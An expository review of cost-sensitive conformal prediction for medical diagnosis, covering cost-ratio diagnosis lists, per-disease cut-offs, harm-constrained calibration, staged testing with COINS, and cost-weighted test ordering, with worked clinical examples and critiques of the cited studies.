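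The first chest-pain patient has probabilities of 0.25 for reflux, 0.17 for embolism and 0.04 for dissection. If the values of these diagnoses, which the cost-ratio rule does not use, are 1, 10 and 40, the ratios are 0.33, 2.0 and 1.7. Embolism and dissection therefore come before reflux, although reflux is more probable than either.

The system needs calibration because the model's estimates of cost may be wrong. For each possible limit, it uses each calibration patient's true diagnosis to compute the highest real cost of any list within the limit. It then adds one imaginary patient with the worst possible cost and raises the limit as far as the budget allows. Suppose costs run from 0 to 100 and the budget is an average of 5. With 99 calibration patients, the total including the imaginary patient may not exceed 500, so the real patients may average only 4.04. With 999 patients, they may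 average 4.90. This guarantees that the expected cost for a new patient stays within the budget. A second version limits the probability that a single patient's cost exceeds a set amount.

Lin and colleagues tested FavMac on intensive care records, hiding 30% of the disease codes in each discharge report for the model to find. In a second task, the model used 26 weeks of insurance claims to predict the codes of the next 26 weeks. The values came from the severity weights that US insurers use, in which metastatic cancer counts more than 25 times as much as uncomplicated diabetes.

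On a scale of 0 to 100, average costs were within 0.1 points of the budget on both full datasets. The best earlier method adds diseases in order of probability. FavMac's lists had 3% to 5% more value than that method's when the average number of false codes was limited, and 14% to 33% more when the chance of too many false codes was limited. Searching every combination of ten common codes did worse than following the single ordered sequence, because the calibration for a full search has to allow for the worst combination within the limit.

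PyHealth, a software library for building health-care models, includes FavMac, so it is relatively easy to try. FavMac's guarantee covers only the cost, so a system can stay within its budget while missing most diseases. The experiments involved checking and predicting codes, where a false entry takes up a reviewer's time, so they don't show that the method makes diagnosis safer.

Adding diagnoses by their ratio of probability to test cost can produce a poor list when the budget is tight. Leskovec shows this weakness in slides on sensor placement, a problem for which researchers developed the greedy method that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues adapted. Suppose a patient has a test budget of 5 units. One diagnosis has a probability of 0.02 and a test that costs 0.1, for a ratio of 0.2. Embolism has a probability of 0.50 and a scan that costs 5, for a ratio of 0.1. The algorithm picks the first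 diagnosis, which leaves 4.9 units, too little for the scan. The list therefore has a total probability of 0.02 instead of 0.50. Leskovec's remedy is to run the algorithm twice, once using the ratio and once ignoring cost, and keep the better result.

### Whether to fix the coverage or the budget

When costs are additive and probabilities are exact, fixing the coverage and fixing the average budget lead to the same lists. In the two-type clinic, maximizing coverage on an average budget of 2.0 units per patient would give the same lists as the 85% target.

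A separate limit for each patient is usually worse than one limit shared across patients. If a hospital can scan 40 of its 100 patients a day, it should scan the 40 for whom the scan is most useful. Capping every list at two diagnoses can waste scans on easy cases and cut off the lists of difficult ones. A cap per patient makes more sense when the limit applies to each patient, such as the radiation one person can safely receive or the number of diagnoses a doctor can consider in a short visit.

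Fixing the coverage is the better choice when misses do far more harm than tests and the clinic can obtain more tests if needed, as is often the case in an emergency department. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* offers some theoretical support for this, finding that prediction sets suit risk-averse decision-makers. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would do better with accurate probabilities and the testing threshold.

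Fixing the coverage and fixing the budget also have different effects when the model gets worse. A clinic that fixes the coverage and recalibrates regularly will get longer lists, and it will soon notice the queue for the scanner. With a fixed budget, the queue stays the same but more patients go home with the wrong diagnosis, which may take weeks to discover. A clinic with a fixed budget therefore also needs a minimum acceptable coverage and a plan for finding more scanner time if coverage falls below it.

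## Keeping dangerous diagnoses that are costly to test for

In the two-type clinic, the cheapest lists that met the 85% target never included embolism. The table shows how much it costs to include it while keeping overall coverage at 85% or more.

| Embolism coverage required | Type A list | Type B list | Overall coverage | Mean cost per patient | Cost per extra embolism listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
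| 0% | Reflux, anxiety | Strain, anxiety | 87.5% | 2.0 | |
| 80% | Reflux, embolism | Strain | 85% | 3.5 | 15 |
| 100% | Reflux, embolism | Strain, embolism | 87.5% | 6.0 | 100 |

Out of 1,000 patients, 100 of type A and 25 of type B have an embolism. Listing embolism for type A costs an extra 1,500 units and catches 100 cases, or 15 units per case. Listing it for type B as well costs another 2,500 units and catches 25 more, or 100 units per case. The last cases of a disease tend to cost the most to catch because they occur in patients to whom the model assigns a low probability of having it.

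The top and bottom rows have the same overall coverage, since both omit the true diagnosis for 125 patients in 1,000. The omitted diagnosis is always embolism in the top row and always anxiety in the bottom row.

Whether the protection is worth its price depends on the harm of missing an embolism, which the cost-ratio rule does not include. Suppose one unit is $100, so the scan costs $500, as it did for the chest-pain patient. The earlier figures, including a treatment benefit of $40,000, gave a testing threshold of 1.9% for embolism. Even type B patients have a 5% probability of embolism, so they should have the scan too. The cost-ratio rule leaves out a test that is worth doing for every patient in the clinic.

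A designer could keep embolism on the type A list by entering a false price below 2 units for the scan in the cost table, but the clinic would then underestimate its spending. It is better to enter the real price and keep embolism on the list in some other way.

### A separate cut-off for each disease

The most direct protection is to calibrate embolism separately, with its own coverage target. The price of the scan then doesn't affect which patients have embolism on their lists, because dividing every embolism probability by 5 also divides the cut-off by 5. If every disease has its own cut-off, test costs matter only when the designer decides which diseases get a 99% target and which get 85%.

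A designer can keep the cost-ratio rule and add a separate coverage guarantee for just the dangerous diseases. The system builds the usual list, then adds embolism whenever embolism's own cut-off allows it. Adding a diagnosis never lowers coverage, so the overall guarantee and the embolism guarantee both hold. However, the method is somewhat wasteful. With an 80% target for embolism, the two-type clinic would pay 4.5 units per patient instead of 3.5, because it would still list anxiety for everyone when it no longer needs to.

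*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* shows how much separate cut-offs can help a small group. Of its 3,434 participants, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 belonged to a mixed group of atypical disorders. When limited to a single category, the model was right for 89% of all records but only 10% of the atypical ones. The researchers set coverage targets of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the other two. The resulting sets included the atypical label for 98% of atypical records and contained an average of 1.85 of the three categories.

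That 98% is partly due to the small number of atypical patients in each calibration set, about 34, a fifth of the 171. With a 95% target, the cut-off is then the largest of the 34 scores, so expected coverage is 34/35, or 97%. The extra coverage makes the lists longer.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared a shared cut-off with separate cut-offs for each class on 15 datasets, three of them from health care. Each dataset had a common and a rare class. With a 90% target, the shared cut-off covered the rare class 30.5% of the time on average, and separate cut-offs covered it 92.2% of the time. Separate cut-offs also raised the share of cases given both labels or neither, which need a human reviewer, from 12.5% to 38.3%.

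Singh and colleagues also report that sending unclear cases to a reviewer saved money when a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm and a review cost half as much as a false alarm. The size of the saving is uncertain because their text and results table give different costs (0.510 and 0.340) for the same baseline.

### When a disease has few past cases

The guarantee for a separate cut-off holds with as few as nine past patients at a 90% target, but only on average across the groups of nine that a hospital might have had. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that such guarantees have little practical value when the calibration set is small.

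With nine past embolism patients, the cut-off is the largest of their nine scores. Embolism coverage falls below 80% if all nine scores are among the lowest 80% of scores for embolism patients in general, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. So about one hospital in eight would have coverage below 80% despite correctly following a procedure with a 90% guarantee. With 99 past patients, the chance is under 1%.

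Many rare diseases have no calibration patients because the hospital used the few it had to train the model. The system can then list the disease for every patient or use the shared cut-off. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) propose predicting the cut-off from the model's weights instead. A classifier stores a row of numbers for each class, and classes with similar rows are easy to confuse. The method learns from well-documented classes how this similarity relates to the right cut-off, then applies a weakened version of that relationship to the others.

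Among ImageNet classes with no calibration cases, the method raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points without increasing average set size. That was 42% of the gain possible if the test labels were already known. On iNaturalist, which has many very rare species, the method produced no gain. It guarantees only overall coverage, so it may make a disease more likely to be included in the prediction set, but it cannot support a safety claim about that disease.

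Pooling several rare diseases under one cut-off gives more calibration patients, but they provide less information than the same number of independent patients would. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined a system that answers only when it is confident, in a task with 207 rare diagnoses. Right and wrong answers clustered by disease, so three cases gave about as much information as one independent case. A pooled guarantee also has the original problem on a smaller scale, since one disease in the pool can have zero coverage while the others make up for it.

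### Weighting rare and dangerous diseases

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* offers a compromise between shared and separate cut-offs. It aims for a high average of the per-disease coverages, in which a disease with ten patients counts as much as one with 10,000. For a given average list length, the best rule is to keep a diagnosis when

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\ge t,$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of all patients who have the disease. If 1% of chest-pain patients have aortic dissection, a patient with a 4% probability has a ratio of 4. If a quarter have reflux, a patient with a 25% probability of reflux has a ratio of 1. Dissection therefore comes first.

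Rarity and danger are different things, so the paper also allows a weight $\omega(y)$ for each disease. Its rule minimizes the length of the lists, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma extends it to test costs:

$$\frac{\omega(y)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)\,\ell(y)}\ge t.$$

In the two-type clinic, dividing by prevalence does not keep embolism on the lists, because anxiety is equally common. If every other disease has a weight of 1, a weight of 4 for embolism produces the lists with 80% embolism coverage, and a weight above 25 produces the lists with 100%. The designer can use the weight to account for the harm of a missed diagnosis separately from the price of the test.

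The system still uses one shared cut-off, so it guarantees only overall coverage. In the paper, the approach was tested on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Mean list length | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off | 1.57 | 421 |
| Shared cut-off, probability divided by prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate cut-offs | 780 | 0 |

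One extra species per list more than halved the number of badly covered species. The separate cut-offs did so poorly because many species had too few photographs for calibration, so they appeared on every list. A hospital with 20 common diagnoses would have less of this problem.

In another experiment, the researchers gave 33 at-risk species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. Coverage of those species rose, the lists became slightly longer, and coverage of the remaining species did not visibly change. This is encouraging for medicine because the dangerous diseases are also a small part of the master list.

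The paper's other method averages the shared and separate cut-offs. With 99% of the weight on the separate ones, the lists averaged 7.6 species instead of 780. The method formally guarantees only 80% coverage when the target is 90%, but actual coverage stayed close to 90%.

### Choosing the list for the action that follows

A missed diagnosis does harm because it leads to the wrong action, so several methods choose which diagnoses to list by considering the action that will follow. These methods need a table that gives the loss for each combination of condition and action. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* includes one for chest X-rays, made with help from an AI system. It is shown here as losses from 0 (best) to 10 (worst).

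| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| More testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The paper's method, risk-averse calibration, selects the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the diagnoses on the list. If the list contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst-case loss is 10 for no action, 8 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 6 for more testing, so the patient gets more tests. If the list contains only "normal", the patient gets no action.

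The method also builds the lists to fit this rule. For each patient, it picks an action and a maximum loss, then lists every condition for which the action stays within that loss. A doctor reading the list would therefore need to know that an improbable condition can be on it just because the chosen action suits that condition.

A system that only minimized expected loss took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-averse calibration reduced that share to below 10% at an alpha of 0.02, while lowering average utility by less than 5%. The guarantee still holds only on average over all patients. The paper acknowledges that this may not be enough and leaves guarantees for individual diseases to future work.

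Risk-averse calibration also ignores every condition that is not on the list, however bad the consequences of missing it. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a charge for those conditions. If $\ell_{\text{in}}$ is the largest loss an action can cause for a condition on the list and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ the largest for one off it, the action's worst-case expected loss is

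$$\ell_{\text{in}}+\alpha\,\max(\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}},\,0).$$

When the list contains only "normal", taking no action has a loss of 0 if the true diagnosis is on the list and 10 if it isn't. At an alpha of 0.05, the total loss is 0.5, far below the 6 for more testing, so the added penalty for off-list diagnoses doesn't change the decision. Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses for serious mismatches by ten. This raises the total loss for taking no action to 5 at the same alpha, and it exceeds the 6 for testing once alpha is above 0.06.

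With the higher losses, risk-averse calibration did much worse as alpha grew, while Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable and made almost no critical mistakes. But the losses for more testing stayed between 0 and 6. With those losses and an alpha of 0.10, more testing is the best action for every possible list, so the system would order it for every patient regardless of the X-ray, which makes critical mistakes easy to avoid.

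*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) guarantees coverage separately for each action. With a 95% target, the list includes the true condition for at least 95% of patients in each group: those who get no action, antibiotics, quarantine or more testing. On the chest X-rays, the average list grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four conditions. The system chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the methods it was compared with never did.

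Like a clinical failure rate, this guarantee can hold even if the lists omit a rare disease every time.

### Harm-constrained conformal prediction

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) tries to limit the share of severe cases that get a harmful action. Coverage alone cannot do this, because a prediction set can include melanoma and still lead to routine follow-up. Before calibration, the designers name the severe conditions and the actions that would be harmful for them. For chest X-rays, all three abnormal labels are severe, and taking no action is harmful. For magnified photographs of skin lesions, melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma are severe, and routine follow-up is harmful.

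For each patient, the method chooses the list $S$ that minimizes

$$\rho(S)-\beta\,p(S\mid x)+\gamma\,p(\text{severe}\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}\{a(S)\text{ is harmful}\}.$$

Here $a(S)$ is the best action for the list under Wang and Dobriban's rule, and $\rho(S)$ is its worst-case expected loss. The second term rewards lists with a high total probability. If the action is harmful, the third term adds a penalty proportional to the patient's probability of a severe condition. The computer tries every possible list, which is easy with eight diagnoses but impossible with 100.

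Suppose the model gives a patient's X-ray an 85% probability of being normal. The calculation below uses $\beta=35.72$ and $\gamma=1.778$, the settings that Li and Yu's procedure selected for X-rays.

| List | Action | Worst-case loss | Probability term | Harm penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No action | 0.50 | −30.36 | 0.27 | −29.60 |
| All four conditions | More testing | 6.00 | −35.72 | 0 | −29.72 |

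The full list has the lower total, so the patient gets more tests. Without the penalty, the "normal" list would have had the lower total, at −29.86. But the penalty has only a small effect at these settings. With it, the system switches to more testing at a 14.7% probability of illness instead of 15.4%.

### Testing the safety claim on separate patients

The formula only produces candidate policies, which are rules that assign each patient a list and an action. To check whether a policy is safe, Li and Yu divide the calibration patients into three equal groups.

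1. Use the first group to fix a set of candidate policies with different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. There were 2,394 candidates for the X-rays.
2. Use the second group to test whether each candidate reaches 95% coverage.
3. Use the third group to test whether its rate of harmful actions is within a budget, such as 1% or 5% of severe cases. The test covers all severe cases together and each severe disease separately.

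Testing thousands of candidate policies raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Li and Yu therefore divide a total allowance of 5% for such false passes among the tests. If $\eta$ is the share for one test and a policy makes no errors in $n$ severe cases, the upper bound on its true error rate is $1-\eta^{1/n}$.

The system certifies a policy that passes both the coverage test and the overall harm test. If no policy passes both, it reports the best available one with its observed results, but without a guarantee. It makes no claim about an individual disease that fails its own test, even if the policy as a whole is certified.

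Squamous-cell carcinoma is the clearest case of a refusal. The policy made no harmful errors in 42 cases, but the upper bound on the harmful error rate was 21.6%, so the disease failed even with a 5% budget. Correcting for multiple statistical tests only partly explains this. With only 42 cases, even a single test with the full 5% allowance would give a bound of 6.9%. Melanoma, with 302 cases, passed at 5%.

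Li and Yu could certify overall policies for the X-rays and the skin photographs with a 5% budget, but nothing with a 1% budget. Certification at 1% for the X-rays would have required at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and only 366 were available. Testing one candidate instead of 2,394 lowers the requirement to 459, which is still more than were available. In a third experiment, on eye photographs of people with diabetes, there were no errors in 65 severe cases, but the upper bound on the error rate was still 13.2%.

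These refusals are probably the most useful part of the method for a hospital. A rare and dangerous disease is most likely to have a perfect record based on very few patients, and an overall certificate would not show that.

### The price of fewer harmful actions

The next table compares Li and Yu's method with Wang and Dobriban's and with a baseline that always takes a safe action. The results are averages over ten splits of the calibration patients, with a harm budget of 1%.

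| Images | Method | Harmful actions in severe cases | Mean loss | Mean list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 4 conditions | Wang and Dobriban | 4.68% | 0.391 | 1.0 |
| | Li and Yu | 0.54% | 1.181 | 1.7 |
| | Always safe | 0% | 2.935 | |
| Skin lesions, 8 conditions | Wang and Dobriban | 1.84% | 1.478 | 5.7 |
| | Li and Yu | 0.66% | 1.530 | 6.2 |
| | Always safe | 0% | 1.249 | |

On the X-rays, harmful actions became almost nine times rarer, but the mean loss tripled. About half of the patients had a severe condition, so for every 100 patients the method prevented roughly two harmful actions and added 79 units of loss. That is about 37 units for each harmful action prevented, on top of the 9 or 10 units that the loss table already assigns to one. The method is worth using only for someone who thinks a missed illness is nearly five times as bad as the table implies, and in that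 case it would be simpler to correct the table.

The harm penalty also accounts for only part of the improvement. Coverage on the X-rays rose from 95% to 99%, which would prevent many errors by itself, and Li and Yu caution that their comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Their procedure set the penalty to zero for the eye photographs and the certified skin policy.

The results depend heavily on the loss table. When Li and Yu halved the losses for harmful actions on the X-rays, no candidate met the 1% budget, and harmful actions rose to 3.05%. They write that a respiratory clinician specified the X-ray losses, but every entry matches the earlier table that *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* made with AI assistance. The table also rates antibiotics as the ideal response to pneumonia cases that Li and Yu label as viral, although antibiotics do not work against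 viruses.

The study also compared modelled actions with past diagnoses, so it provides no evidence about what happens to patients. Because half of the X-ray patients were ill, their data are a poor test of how well the method keeps a rare disease in the prediction set.

### Do long lists shift the burden to patients?

A list that includes six of eight possible skin diagnoses rules out only two, so one could object that such a system avoids missed diagnoses by sending patients for tests they don't need. Li and Yu acknowledge that their formula doesn't penalize long lists.

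But the length of a list is a poor measure of its burden. Each of Li and Yu's lists leads to a single action, so a patient with six possible skin conditions may have one biopsy rather than six tests. The loss table also assigns a loss of 6 units to more testing on a healthy person, so the mean loss already includes the burden of needless tests. On the X-rays, the mean loss was well below what it would have been if every patient had received a safe action.

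The objection holds for the skin photographs. Always taking a safe action led to no harmful errors and a lower mean loss than Li and Yu's method, so the lists made the decisions worse. Any clinic considering such a system should first compare it with always taking a safe action, because the comparison needs no new data.

Long lists may also result from a weak model. Zhu and colleagues found that risk-averse calibration listed 3.25 of the four X-ray conditions on average. Li and Yu used the same method, image collection, losses and 95% target, and got an average of 1.02. Their newer image classifier is the most obvious explanation, although software differences could also have contributed. If the classifier is the reason, a better one would spare patients more needless tests than any of the rules in this section.

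Referring uncertain cases to a doctor can shift the burden from patients to staff. Li and Yu added this option to the X-ray experiment and treated a referral as harmless. With a penalty of 0.7 units per referral, the system referred 22% of patients, and the mean loss on one split fell from 1.080 to 0.284. With a penalty of 0.3 units, the system referred everyone, so a hospital that undervalues its doctors' time would get a system that makes no decisions.

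When each diagnosis needs its own test, the cost per extra case found is the best guide to how much protection to provide. In the two-type clinic, full protection against embolism cost at most $10,000 per extra case, and the benefit of treating each case was $40,000, so the longer lists were justified. Suppose instead that a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and has so few past cases that separate calibration puts it on every list. If its test costs $500, the clinic spends $500,000 to find one case, which is more than the $400,000 benefit assumed earlier for treating a dissection. The clinic would do better to leave the disease off the automatic lists and tell its doctors that the system does not check for it.

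## Ordering tests in stages and stopping early

Doctors usually order one test, look at the result and then decide whether to order another. A system that supports this has to produce a new prediction set after each result, and the doctor may act on any of these sets. The obvious method is to calibrate each stage separately, using the calibration patients' scores at that stage. Each set then has 90% coverage on its own, but a doctor who reads several sets for the same patient has a higher chance of seeing at least one that omits the true diagnosis.

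### Why separate calibration fails

Any-stage coverage is the probability that every set reported during a staged work-up contains the true diagnosis. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *COINS*, simulated a problem with three classes and three stages, and calibrated each stage separately for a miss rate of 0.10. Over 500 repetitions with 1,000 calibration cases each, the chance that at least one set reported so far had missed the true class rose from 0.099 at stage one to 0.213 by stage three. The final figure would have been near 0.10 if all three stages had missed the same cases, and about 0.30 if no two stages had missed the same case.

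The problem remains even if only the last list counts, because patients stop at different stages. Suppose 1,000 patients have a clinical examination, and testing stops for anyone whose list has a single diagnosis. The stage-one lists omit the true disease for 100 patients. Of these, 70 are among the 600 who stop, and 30 are among the 400 who go on. Stage two would also miss 100 patients if all 1,000 reached it, but 80 of those misses are among the 400 who do, because they are the difficult cases. In total, 150 patients end up with a list that omits their disease, so coverage is 85%, although each stage has 90% coverage when applied to all 1,000 patients.

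Any-stage coverage rules this out because, if the set at every stage contains the true diagnosis, so does the set at the stage where the doctor stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

Any-stage coverage is a strict standard because it counts a miss at stage one even if stage two corrects it. Putting a diagnosis back on the list therefore never improves any-stage coverage, and Li and colleagues' method removes diagnoses permanently. This keeps the lists short, but it's awkward in a clinic. If the method removes aortic dissection after an early blood test and a later scan shows a torn aorta, the list will still omit dissection, so the doctor has to be free to overrule it.

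### Splitting the permitted misses

The simplest way to get any-stage coverage is a Bonferroni split, which divides the permitted miss rate among the stages. With an alpha of 0.10 and two stages, the designer might allow 8% at the first and 2% at the second. The chance of a miss at either stage is then at most 8% + 2% = 10%.

With 99 calibration patients, the stage-one cut-off is the 92nd smallest stage-one score, and the stage-two cut-off is the 98th smallest stage-two score. A diagnosis has to pass both to stay on the list.

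The sum usually overstates the miss rate. A patient with an unusual form of a disease may have a high score both before and after the biopsy, and the split counts that patient against the limit twice. The real miss rate is then below 10%, and the lists are longer than necessary.

### A budget of exclusions

Li and colleagues' method, COINS, avoids the double counting by treating the permitted misses as a fixed number of patients to exclude. That number is $(n+1)\alpha$, rounded down, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients. With 99 calibration patients and an alpha of 0.10, it is ten. Suppose the designer assigns eight exclusions to stage one and two to stage two. For each candidate diagnosis, the procedure is as follows.

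1. Add the new patient to the 99 calibration patients, as if the candidate were the true diagnosis. This makes 100 patients.
2. At stage one, exclude the eight patients with the highest stage-one scores.
3. At stage two, compute new scores for the 92 patients who remain, and exclude the two with the highest.
4. If the new patient is among those excluded at either stage, take the candidate off the list from then on.

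When the candidate is the true diagnosis, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 100. The procedure excludes ten of them, so the chance of a miss at any stage is exactly 10%, ignoring ties.

COINS counts each excluded calibration patient only once, which lowers the second cut-off. Suppose the four highest stage-two scores among the calibration patients are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82, and stage one already excluded the patients with 0.97 and 0.90. The Bonferroni cut-off is the second highest of all the scores, 0.95, while the COINS cut-off is the second highest of the remaining scores, 0.82. If the score is 1 minus the probability, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.18 to stay on the list under COINS, compared with 0.05 under Bonferroni. Both methods use the same stage-one cut-offs, so COINS never produces a longer list than the matching Bonferroni split.

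Li and colleagues also prove that a designer loses little by using exclusion procedures. If another method has the same exact guarantee, never restores a diagnosis it has removed, and ignores the order of the calibration patients, then some exclusion procedure can produce the same sets.

The exclusion budget must be a whole number, which matters for rare diseases. If a hospital calibrates separately for a disease, using nine past patients who had it and a 90% target, it gets one exclusion, so it can remove the disease from the list at only one stage. To have one exclusion at each of two stages, it needs 19 patients.

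### The biopsy experiment

Li and colleagues applied COINS to a real staged diagnosis, using data from 366 patients with one of six skin diseases that all cause redness and scaling. The first stage used 12 features from a clinical examination, and the second added 22 from a skin biopsy. The aim was to spare patients the biopsy when the examination was enough.

The examination cost 1 unit and the biopsy 2. Testing stopped once a patient's list had at most one diagnosis. A patient whose list still had more than one after the biopsy incurred a penalty of 5 for further assessment. The utility was 1 minus 0.2 times the total cost, which gives 0.8 for a patient who stopped after the examination, 0.4 for one who stopped after the biopsy, and −0.6 for one who needed further assessment.

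The study compared five methods at an alpha of 0.10, over 500 random splits of the patients into training, calibration and test groups. Two of the methods learned how to divide the exclusions between the stages, one by maximizing the utility and the other by minimizing the length of the final list. They used half of the calibration patients to learn this division and the other half to set the final cut-offs, for the same reason that a designer needs fresh patients after tuning $\lambda$. The mean costs below follow from the utilities.

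| Method | Any-stage miss rate | Utility | Mean cost | Share of budget at stage one | Mean length of final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration | 0.157 | 0.751 | 1.25 | | 0.850 |
| Bonferroni, equal split | 0.084 | 0.669 | 1.66 | 50% | 0.935 |
| COINS, equal split | 0.100 | 0.670 | 1.65 | 50% | 0.913 |
| COINS, tuned for cost | 0.103 | 0.703 | 1.49 | 84% | 0.946 |
| COINS, tuned for final list length | 0.100 | 0.430 | 2.85 | 5% | 0.912 |

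Separate calibration had the highest utility only because its miss rate was more than 50% above the permitted level. Among the methods that controlled the miss rate, tuning for cost had the highest utility. The miss rate of 0.103 is within sampling error of the target.

Tuning for cost allocated 84% of the budget to stage one, where an exclusion can make a biopsy unnecessary. The mean cost was 1.49 units, and since each biopsy adds at least 2 units, at most about 24% of patients had one. Tuning for final list length kept almost the whole budget for stage two, where the biopsy results separate the diseases better. The final lists were 0.03 diagnoses shorter on average, but the mean cost was 2.85 units, close to the 3 units for a patient who has the biopsy and gets an answer. A designer who judged a staged system only by its final list would therefore choose the version that sends far more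 patients for a biopsy.

As Li and colleagues raised the price of the biopsy from 1 to 5 units, the version tuned for cost moved more of its budget to stage one. The allocation in the version tuned for list length did not change, because its objective does not include prices.

These savings came mainly from the tuning, and the exclusion method itself contributed little. With an equal split, COINS had almost the same utility as Bonferroni (0.670 against 0.669) and used up more of the permitted misses. Since both methods have the same stage-one cut-offs, a Bonferroni split that favoured stage one would probably have achieved much of the gain, but the experiment did not include one.

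The mean list lengths also show a problem with the stopping rule. A mean below 1 is possible only if some lists are empty, and with separate calibration at least 15% of the final lists were empty. The rule treats an empty list as resolved, so a patient whose examination fits none of the six diseases goes home without a biopsy. Li and colleagues suggest replacing an empty list with the model's most probable diagnosis, which does not raise the miss rate. A clinic should probably order the biopsy instead, since the model's diagnoses fit these patients least well.

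A 10% miss rate is also too high for dangerous diseases, and a stricter target would leave few exclusions to divide between the stages. With about 78 patients available for setting the final cut-offs, a 98% target would allow only one exclusion across both stages.

### Diagnostic policies that weigh tests against errors

COINS determines which diagnoses remain after each test, but not which test to order next. Research on that choice is much older. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2005) describes a diagnostic policy, which specifies either the next test or a diagnosis for every possible combination of results. The best policy has the lowest expected total of test costs and misdiagnosis costs.

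In their example, a doctor pays $0.50 to learn a patient's age and $1 to measure body mass index, then declares the patient healthy. If the patient has diabetes, the error costs $100 and the total is $101.50. The cost-ratio rule leaves out the cost of misdiagnosis. If the cost assigned to a missed embolism were high enough, the best policy would include the scan without any special protection for it.

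Earlier programs by Norton (1989), Nunez (1991) and Tan (1993) favoured cheap tests but had no explicit way to weigh test costs against errors. Turney's ICET program (1995) included both test costs and error costs, and chose tests by their estimated cost and how much information they provide.

Finding the best policy is hard because a policy has to cover so many situations. If each of 30 tests has either not been done or given one of three results, there are $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible combinations. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich used a search algorithm that skips combinations that can't be part of the best policy. On five diagnostic datasets, it usually found better policies than greedy methods, which look only one step ahead. Searching more policies also raises the risk of finding one that suits the training patients by chance, so they added safeguards against this to the search.

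They list several assumptions that would not hold in a hospital. They assume that tests have no effect on the patient, give the same result when repeated, and return the result before the doctor has to choose again. They also assume that the doctor orders tests one at a time, with no discount for running several blood tests on one sample.

### Information gain and cost

Most recent systems use a greedy method. They choose the test that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis the most for its cost. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

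$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result.

Suppose a hypothetical patient has a 50% probability of embolism, 25% of reflux and 25% of muscular pain, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If a lung scan settles whether the patient has an embolism, half of the time it leaves no uncertainty, and the other half it leaves two equally likely diagnoses, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so the scan gains 1 bit. The table compares the scan with an endoscopy that settles whether the patient has reflux and a cheap blood test that gains 0.1 bits.

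| Test | Cost | Expected gain in bits | Gain per $1,000 | Gain minus 0.001 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | $20 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| Lung scan | $500 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Endoscopy | $1,500 | 0.81 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The two ways of including cost put different tests first. Dividing by cost favors the blood test, although it provides little information. *EvoClinician* (2026) presents this ratio as an efficiency score for multi-turn diagnosis, although its automated grader only approximates the ratio. Subtracting a charge for cost favors the scan. It also gives a stopping point, because a test with a negative value, like the endoscopy here, isn't worth ordering.

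Several studies from 2026 used Medicare prices to test such rules. *CDPR* (2026) adds a table of US examination costs to hospital cases, citing Medicare's laboratory fee schedule. It charges each billing group only once per case, so that a charge shared by several tests is not counted more than once.

In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, Bingham (2026) applied the subtraction rule to 202,971 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one US hospital. The system had to identify which of 21 acute conditions a patient had. It could order up to 30 panels of tests, which together cost $408.80 at 2026 Medicare rates. With a budget of $30, it spent $27.07 on average and reached a macro-F1 of 0.180. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every condition the same weight. The best competing method scored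 0.169 and spent $24.28.

In that experiment, the system could buy any test recorded during the admission, including tests that doctors ordered late because they already suspected something. Bingham also reports a more realistic experiment on 64,766 admissions, using only the tests available within 12 hours. The rule scored 0.188 with tests costing $17.28, compared with 0.170 and $22.12 for the strongest alternative.

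Bingham then separated the effects of test order and early stopping. Accounting for cost in the order made almost no difference. Stopping when no remaining test was worth its price cut the mean cost from $28.52 to $20.31, but also lowered the macro-F1 from 0.190 to 0.176. The savings therefore came from doing fewer tests. Dividing by cost gave nearly the same results as subtracting it under the same stopping rule.

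None of these scores is good enough for a clinic. In one analysis, $30 of tests removed only about 7% of the initial uncertainty about the diagnosis. The experiments can show which rule is more cost-effective, but not that any of them is a good use of money.

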